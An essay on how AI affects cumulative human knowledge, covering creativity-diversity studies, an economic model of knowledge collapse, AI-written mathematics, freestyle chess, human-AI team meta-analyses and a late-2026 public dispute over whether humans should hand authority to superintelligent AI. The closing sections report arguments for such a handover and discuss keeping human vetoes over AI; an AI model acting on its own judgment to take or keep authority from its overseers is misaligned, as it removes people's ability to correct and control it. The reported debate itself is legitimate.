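Anthropologists use the term "cumulative culture" for knowledge and skills that build up over generations. People copy what others do, change it, keep the changes that work and teach them to the next generation. Someone designing a bicycle today doesn't have to invent the chain, the spokes or the air-filled tyre. The process needs a supply of different ideas, a way to pick out the good ones, and people who can learn them.

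AI now plays a part in how people generate, test and share ideas. Chatbots suggest ideas, software such as proof checkers tests them, and people ask a model questions they would once have asked a teacher or colleague. A gain in one part of this process can cause a loss in another. If everyone learns from the same source, for instance, good ideas spread faster, but people have fewer different ideas to choose from.

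### Better stories that resemble one another

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one short idea for a story, and others could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered AI. Stories by writers who could get up to five ideas scored 8.1 percent higher for novelty than those written without AI, and 9 percent higher for usefulness, meaning roughly how publishable they were.

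The stories in the AI groups were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser converted each story into an embedding and measured its similarity to the average of the others in its group. Access to one AI idea raised the similarity by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale. This shift was about a tenth of the 8.1-point range among unaided stories, which is noticeable but far from uniformity.

These writers could request ideas but could not develop them with the model. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) describes a more interactive experiment, in which writers moved away from the AI's first suggestions as they worked and recovered much, but not all, of the lost diversity. The loss is greater when AI does all the writing. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev, in which human essays added about two to eight times as much to the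 diversity of a collection as GPT-4's did.

The effect on a whole population depends on how many people use the same AI. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, measure diversity as the average difference between two works chosen at random. If a share x of people use the AI, both works come from AI users with probability x², neither does with probability (1 − x)², and one does with probability 2x(1 − x). Diversity is therefore

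D(x) = (1 − x)²D₀ + 2x(1 − x)Dₘ + x²D₁

where D₀ is the average difference between two unaided works, D₁ between two AI-assisted works, and Dₘ between one of each.

If D₀ and Dₘ are both 0.6 and D₁ is 0.4, diversity falls to 0.59 when a quarter of people use the AI, to 0.55 when half do, and to 0.4 when everyone does. The loss grows with the square of the share of people using the AI, so a study of early users could easily miss it. If Dₘ were 0.65, because the AI's ideas differed from what people usually think of, diversity would rise slightly at first.

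Nguyen and colleagues collected 50 works for each of eight tasks under each way of working. One task asked why the stars might be disappearing one by one. In three sample answers, people blamed a passing cloud, aliens draining the stars, and an artist erasing an illusion, while all three sample answers from the model involved dark matter. Diversity fell most when people simply copied the AI's answer, and less when a person wrote the draft or edited it. It was better preserved when people could work through ideas with the AI, and when the AI drew on a mixture of sources, such as several models or personas. Companies could therefore design their systems to prevent some of this loss, but a user who wants one good answer quickly has little reason to ask for a more varied system.

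### Does AI narrow science?

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences and uses a language model to identify those that relied on AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations. But samples of AI papers covered a 4.63 percent narrower range of topics than samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 percent less likely to cite one another, which suggests that researchers were concentrating on popular results and building less on one another's work.

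The 4.63 percent measures the difference between two groups of papers, though Hao and colleagues present it as a contraction of science. Only 0.75 percent of the papers in the study used AI, too few to have narrowed science as a whole by that much. The figure is better evidence of what might happen if most research came to resemble AI research. Most of the AI papers used methods that predate language models. The study also can't show that AI caused the narrowing. Hao and colleagues found that AI research clusters where data are plentiful, so the same scientists might have chosen those topics anyway.

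*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) seems to find the opposite. Papers that used AI tended to be more novel, both in the subjects they studied and in how they combined existing ideas, and to be cited more, although the results depended on how researchers used the AI. Both studies can be right because, as with the stories, each paper can be more novel than it would have been without AI while the papers as a group are more similar to each other.

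### A model of knowledge collapse

Variety matters little if people stop learning what earlier generations found out. Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, and two co-authors have modelled how AI might cause this. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, distinguish general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. Their main model makes four assumptions:

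- A good decision needs both kinds, and specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge.
- When people make an effort to learn about their own case, they also add a little to everyone's general knowledge, but they get no personal benefit from that part.
- AI supplies specific knowledge only.
- General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes.

In simplified notation, general knowledge develops according to

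1/X′ = 1/(X + cNe) + D

Here X is the current stock of general knowledge, measured by how precise the community's shared estimate is, and X′ is the stock in the next period. N is the number of people who pool what they learn, e is the effort each makes, c is how much general knowledge a unit of effort yields, and D is how much the world changes between periods, which reduces the stock.

More accurate AI advice makes people's own effort less worthwhile, so they learn less, and the general knowledge that makes the advice useful shrinks. Whether this decline reinforces itself depends on the elasticity of effort, which is how sharply people cut back when effort benefits them less. If people are making just enough effort to keep a small stock of general knowledge steady, and a shock then halves the stock, the benefit of effort falls to about 71 percent of its previous level, and the effort needed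 to keep the stock steady falls to 25 percent.

| Elasticity of effort | Effort people now make, compared with before | What happens to knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 percent | Recovers |
| 4 | 25 percent | Borderline |
| 6 | 12.5 percent | Keeps falling |

In the main model, when the elasticity is above 4, a community whose knowledge falls below a certain level continues to lose knowledge until almost none is left. Once AI advice becomes accurate enough, this happens however much knowledge the community starts with. When the elasticity is below 4, there is no such threshold, but knowledge still shrinks gradually as AI improves and approaches zero as the advice becomes perfect. In both cases, moderately accurate AI makes people better off and very accurate AI eventually makes them worse off.

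An elasticity of 4 is high. It means that if the return on effort falls by 10 percent, people put in about a third less effort. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) points out that nobody has estimated the true value. It probably varies by field, since a medical student has to pass the exams however good the software is.

The best evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions fell by about a quarter compared with similar sites and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. Programmers presumably still had the same problems but solved them in private, where nobody else could learn from the answers. Kallel and El Louadi note that the same reasoning might still exist in private chats and company records, where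 the public can't see it. People may also spend the time they save on harder problems and share what they learn, a possibility the model leaves out.

### What would break the model

In the model, better pooling of what people learn always helps, but with diminishing returns. Once the pool is large, each tenfold increase in its size raises the level of AI accuracy it can withstand by the same amount. AI could do some of this pooling by spreading general knowledge more widely. Acemoglu and colleagues show that this prevents the decline only if pooling improves fast enough as AI advice improves.

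Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, find that specialised AI systems trained on local or topic-specific data improve learning, and that replacing them with a single global system makes people worse informed about at least one subject. A market in which most people consult the same two or three models is closer to having a single global system.

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that each generation in the model is identical and disappears before the next arrives, whereas real generations overlap and older people pass on what they know. This teaching could slow a collapse considerably. But older people can teach only what they once learned, so if each generation learns less, overlap only delays the loss, unless the prospect of teaching makes people study harder.

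AI that creates general knowledge is a more serious challenge to the model. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for it in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as formal proof, and find that knowledge then settles at a low level instead of disappearing. They also consider a drastic remedy: regulators would block AI advice until people had rebuilt their general knowledge, then permanently limit the accuracy of that advice. Kallel and El Louadi consider this politically infeasible and would rather improve how people pool their knowledge. Deliberately making a medical AI less accurate would harm identifiable patients now for a benefit nobody has yet measured.

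### Mathematics in autumn 2026

Mathematics is a good test of what happens when AI adds directly to shared human knowledge. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. A mathematician who spent a week on each family would need more than seven years to get through them.

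For OpenAI's earlier *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August, staff helped prepare the manuscripts, but the model produced the mathematical arguments. The mathematician Terence Tao has described a different arrangement, "big mathematics", in which people in large collaborations do the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work (*IEEE Spectrum*, quoted in Willison, 2026).

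Checking proofs is now partly automatic too. Soon after the release, about 42 percent of the main results had proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the result is new or worth knowing. Tao expects people to keep deciding which results matter and how to present them, and warns that a shortage of proofs could turn into an overload, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

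Suppose a computer has verified a public proof that nobody has understood. In one sense the human species knows the result, because engineers who found it could rely on it, as they rely every day on theorems they couldn't prove. But a mathematician who understands a proof can also explain why the result is true and adapt the method to another problem, and nobody can yet do that with this one.

Humanity can know things that only a few people understand. Perhaps a dozen people follow a typical research proof, and everyone else can ask them. If nobody understands a proof, humanity has the result much as Otto would have an address that someone else had written in his notebook. AI may be able to fill the gap by explaining the proof to anyone who asks. That works only while some people have enough training to follow the explanation and notice when it is wrong, and Acemoglu and colleagues fear that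 people will stop acquiring this kind of general knowledge.

Their model also assumes that everyone can use public knowledge without effort as soon as it exists, but in October the hard part was absorbing the mathematical results. When Vinge wrote of technical riches that people "never properly absorbed", he was describing a world without superhuman minds, and he expected such minds to change that. AI now produces mathematical results faster than any person could, but people still have to absorb them if the human species is to benefit in more than the engineer's sense.

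OpenAI has promised to fund workshops on understanding major AI-produced results. It also set up an independent advisory group of mathematicians, which urged AI companies to publish results promptly, avoid using them for marketing, and disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI published estimates of the computing power and summaries of some of the model's reasoning, but did not name the model or release the prompts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Without the prompts, other researchers can study the results but learn less about how to produce more.

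### Who gets the tools

One of Vinge's informal reviewers warned him that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge took the warning seriously because people evolved to treat competition as deadly, and he thought a machine built from scratch might be more benign than an amplified person. He also expected truly productive work to fall to an ever smaller and more elite share of humanity.

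In the story experiment, AI narrowed the gap between more and less creative writers. Those who had scored low on a creativity test gained most, and with five AI ideas their stories were rated about as highly as those of the most creative writers, who gained almost nothing. Hao and colleagues found signs that AI widened the gap between scientists. Scientists who used AI became project leaders 1.37 years earlier on average, and their teams included fewer junior researchers (1.99 compared with 2.89). Scientists who were already doing well may have adopted AI sooner, but AI users still had an advantage when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers.

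The experiment gave everyone in a group the same tool for one short task, so differences in skill at using it had little chance to matter. Over a career, some people get better tools, start using them earlier and know better what to ask. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* suggests that experienced researchers may use AI especially effectively because they are better at choosing problems and interpreting results.

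The figure of more than a billion users is a poor guide to inequality because it counts a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe the same as a company that runs hundreds of agents. To measure it, surveys would have to record which models people use, for how long and for what work. The clearest gap is between AI companies and everyone else. Anyone can read the 722 manuscripts, but OpenAI chose which problems to give the model, and had set no date for letting other people use the model when it published the results.

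## Could augmented people keep pace with machines?

Augmented people can keep pace only in work where they still add something that machines lack. In chess, people stopped adding anything to a computer's play within about twenty years of a computer beating the world champion. Keeping authority over machines is a separate matter, because people often control others who know more than they do.

### Vinge's easier road

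In a 1993 paper, Vinge argued that amplifying people was very likely a much easier road to superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved." Vinge thought engineers would only have to build on a mind that already worked, while to build AI they would have to figure out what people really are and then make machines that are all of that.

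The best outcome Vinge could imagine was that people would become their own successors, so nobody would have to keep pace with a separate race of machines. Their knowledge of where they came from would temper any injustice, and they would be kind to those who chose to stay unaltered.

In the 33 years since, AI has advanced much faster than any interface to the brain. AI now proves theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, while the best implants still can't match the speed of ordinary speech. Vinge was right that evolution had solved the hardest problems, but engineers can barely read or edit its solution, the brain. AI developers also avoided the step he thought was so hard, working out what people are, by training large networks on what people had written. They can copy a network, retrain it and delete the failures, which nobody may do with a brain.

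Vinge also expected advances in AI to help amplify human intelligence, and they have. Most of the amplification people get today comes from AI used through an ordinary screen. This kind of amplification can't get ahead of AI, because it improves only when AI does.

### The arithmetic of the human step

Suppose a project used to take 100 hours, and 10 of those hours need a person. If machines do the other 90 hours' work a hundred times as fast, it takes 0.9 hours. The whole project now takes 10.9 hours, so it goes about 9 times as fast. In general,

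speed-up = 1/(h + (1 − h)/s)

where h is the share of the work that needs a person and s is how many times faster the machines do the rest. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law and use it for programs in which some steps can't run side by side.

| Share that needs a person | Machines 10 times as fast | Machines 100 times as fast | Machines take no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
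| 10 percent | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1 percent | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The formula gives a good reason to augment people. If better tools let the person work twice as fast, the project would take 5.9 hours instead of 10.9. Making the machines another ten times faster would save less than one hour. As machines get faster, speeding up the person cuts a larger share of the project's total time.

But a rival who found a way to do without the person would finish in one hour. To match that, the augmented person would have to do ten hours' work in six minutes, which is a hundred times as fast as before and as fast as the machines. The same holds whatever the person's share of the work (h) and the machines' speed (s). If people decide at only about ten bits a second, a faster link to the brain won't bring them near that speed. Shrinking the person's share is much easier, and cutting it from 10 percent to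 1 percent raises the overall speed-up from 9 times to 50 times.

The formula holds only if the work needs a person. It may need one because people can do something that machines can't, or because a law or an employer requires human approval. Chess is a good test of the first reason.

### What happened to freestyle chess

In 1993 Vinge suggested letting human–computer teams enter chess tournaments, hoping this would advance intelligence amplification as letting computers enter had advanced AI. Garry Kasparov tried a similar idea in June 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue. He and Veselin Topalov played six games in León, Spain, each using a computer, and drew 3–3.

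In online "freestyle" chess tournaments, players could use any mixture of people and programs. Eight main events were held between 2005 and 2008. Two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Stephen Zackery, won the first, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Many people concluded that a person who worked well with a machine could beat both the best people and the best machines.

The computer scientist Kenneth Regan tested this in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, which compares 850 performances from those events with 849 by programs playing alone in the same years. A stronger program from 2013 was used to evaluate the moves. Teams gave 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched its choice of move, but their mistakes were slightly larger on average than those of the programs playing alone. The evidence that people improved the play is therefore mixed, even for the years when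 teams were supposed to be at their best. Teams that consulted several programs may have matched the 2013 program more often because they chose moves that most programs recommended.

The person's main job was often to choose between programs that gave conflicting advice. The economist Tyler Cowen, who had championed these teams in a book, later wrote in *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (Marginal Revolution, 2024) that programs had for years been too strong for this to make sense. In a 2017 freestyle tournament, a program playing alone came first, and the best human–computer team came third. Choosing between programs has since become useful again, but now another program does it. Researchers combined up to ten differently trained versions of the chess program AlphaZero, and the combination played better than the original.

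People lasted longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use any program. In 2017, Jon Edwards won a game with a move that he found himself and then confirmed by computer. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes how quickly this changed once programs began to use neural networks. Edwards had won a major event in 1996 with nine more wins than losses, but he won the 32nd world championship with two more, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Strong events now often end with every game drawn.

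Edwards thinks people's main remaining hope is to plan very slow manoeuvres that programs can't see far enough ahead to prevent. He tried one in the world final and spent 37 moves getting his opponent to advance a pawn. The next stage would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules count as a draw, so he had to try something else, and the game still ended in a draw.

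Good play on both sides in chess usually leads to a draw, so a player who adds nothing can still draw by following the program. A run of draws therefore doesn't mean that the person is doing harm. Science and business have no comparable limit on how good a result can be, and there a person who added nothing would slow the machine down.

*Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, who thought that human-computer teams had been useful for barely a decade in chess and a year at best in Go. A commenter objected that one can't generalise from games with fixed rules and no hidden information to everything people do. Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov had been happy to generalise when they liked the lesson. The commenter's objection is sound, and it also means the early success of chess teams was never good evidence about other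 work.

### Teams against AI alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that cover a much wider range of tasks than chess. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

The result depended heavily on which was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both by 0.46 SD. When the AI was better, the team fell 0.54 SD short of it. One research group ran the same design on different tasks, and two of them show the pattern in the percentage of correct answers:

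| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81 | 73 | 90 |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |

In more than 95 percent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. Working with AI also improved people's performance over working alone the most when the AI was stronger than they were. AI can therefore help people most on tasks where it would do better without them.

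Teams performed worse when choosing between fixed options (−0.27 SD) and seemed to perform better when creating something (+0.19 SD), though the improvement could be due to chance. Creative work often combines an idea, which the person may supply, with routine detail, which the AI can fill in. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision.

Nearly all of these systems were older than today's chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. AI agents found the studies and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 results, because few experiments test the AI by itself. Teams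 did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

Both analyses probably make teams look a little worse than they are. When a person and an AI score about equally, the higher score, picked after the fact, is partly luck, and a user who has to choose between them in advance can't rely on it. But the analysis of generative AI includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the models in it are far weaker than current ones. If a stronger AI gains less from a human partner, the loss today could be larger.

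People still add a lot in some fields. In AI research, agents have done much better under human direction than alone, and the field may now be roughly where chess was in 2005.

### Enhancing people first

One way to keep AI from outrunning people is to slow it down until they catch up. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants an international halt to the development of more powerful AI and has suggested using the time to make people more intelligent, so that they can work out how to build AI safely. Elon Musk wants to amplify the brain for a similar reason, but doesn't make this conditional on a halt. According to Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, he expects superintelligence to leave people "like pet Labradors" unless they can merge their minds with computers.

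Many more people support the proposal to slow AI than the proposal to enhance humans. In October 2025, a group of scientists, policymakers and actors called for a pause on superintelligence until it is proved safe and controllable, as Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) reports. They could support a pause without also supporting changes to people's brains.

Augmenting people enough to keep pace with machines would take far longer than most pauses in AI development would last. Memory implants have so far produced only small gains, in people with epilepsy. Choosing embryos for intelligence would be slower still, because a child born in 2028 would not turn 25 until 2053. Some forecasters expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, and halving the speed of AI progress would postpone that by about a year.

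A pause that covered all AI would also hold back enhancement, since the best speech implants depend on AI models. To avoid this, governments would have to restrict the most powerful general models while leaving researchers free to improve specialised ones.

Vinge thought that competition would defeat any such restraint. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that forbids one only ensures that somebody else gets it first. That isn't always true, since countries have held back from cloning people, though cloning offers much less of an advantage. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports a similar problem among AI companies, whose leaders increasingly think they can't safely slow down on their own and are urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. OpenAI's chief scientist,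 Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs" seems absurd to anyone who has grasped the stakes. These statements are evidence that some AI leaders want to slow down, but nobody has yet arranged for everyone to do it together.

It's also unclear whether enhanced people would be safer than machines. They would start with recognisable human motives, which nobody can guarantee in an AI. But people seek power, and Vinge feared that enhancement would create a sinister elite. He also suggested that a mind that grew vast enough might feel little kinship with the person it had once been, so its human motives might not last. Enhanced researchers could also build dangerous AI sooner, unless the pause still bound them.

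### The dispute of November 2026

Even if people can't match machines, they might still decide what machines do. On November 25, 2026, AI companies began arguing publicly about whether people should always keep that control, when Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. According to Mills, they reason that once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters demonstrably better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical, just as it would be to insist on human drivers after self-driving cars had proved safer.

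Mills linked this view to remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February Amodei had said of life-critical decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Rivals had already argued for human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman said that curing cancer in exchange for losing all agency and control was "a terrible sales pitch," according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said it is extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, but that they don't all think it would be good.

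Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will (text in NDTV Profit, *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*). He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He doubted this, but argued that people should reject autocracy even if the claim were true, and that this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI." He distinguished governing from tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where more automation could save many lives. Anthropic added that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

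Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" without "actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, agreed (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). These companies all sell systems that do more and more work unsupervised, and their leaders all say that AI should not govern. They have not settled where a task ends and governing begins. For example, deciding which patient gets a scarce organ is a life-critical task, but it is also a choice about whose life counts for more.

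### Authority without equal ability

People often hold authority over others who are better at the work. Shareholders can dismiss a chief executive whose job none of them could do, and a patient can refuse an operation that the surgeon recommends. This works because they can see some of the results, turn to somebody else, and expect the other person to comply. Superintelligent AI would make each of these harder. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within five to twenty years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics or science, according to Castro. If that happens, people could keep all their formal powers but have no basis for using them.

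Keeping people in charge can also make the work slower and less accurate. If human approvals made up 1 percent of the work, machines that did the rest a hundred times as fast would speed up the whole only about fiftyfold. In the hotel-review experiment, giving people the final say cut accuracy from 73 to 69 percent. Amodei's distinction amounts to a claim that human authority is always worth these losses in government but only sometimes in driving. But the experiments measured average accuracy on tasks where the AI was trying to give the right answer. They didn't test cases where the AI's aims are wrong, which is when a human veto matters most.

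Augmentation could help people keep authority over machines even if it never lets them match machines. To overrule an AI sensibly, someone has to understand its proposal well enough to spot the flaws. That is easier than producing the proposal. AI tools that explain, summarise and look for errors could help, though people would then have to trust those tools.

The pressure to reduce the human share of the work is probably strongest in AI research. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September. Amodei wrote that he doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, and that "we may want limits" on such self-improvement, but he didn't say what those limits should be.
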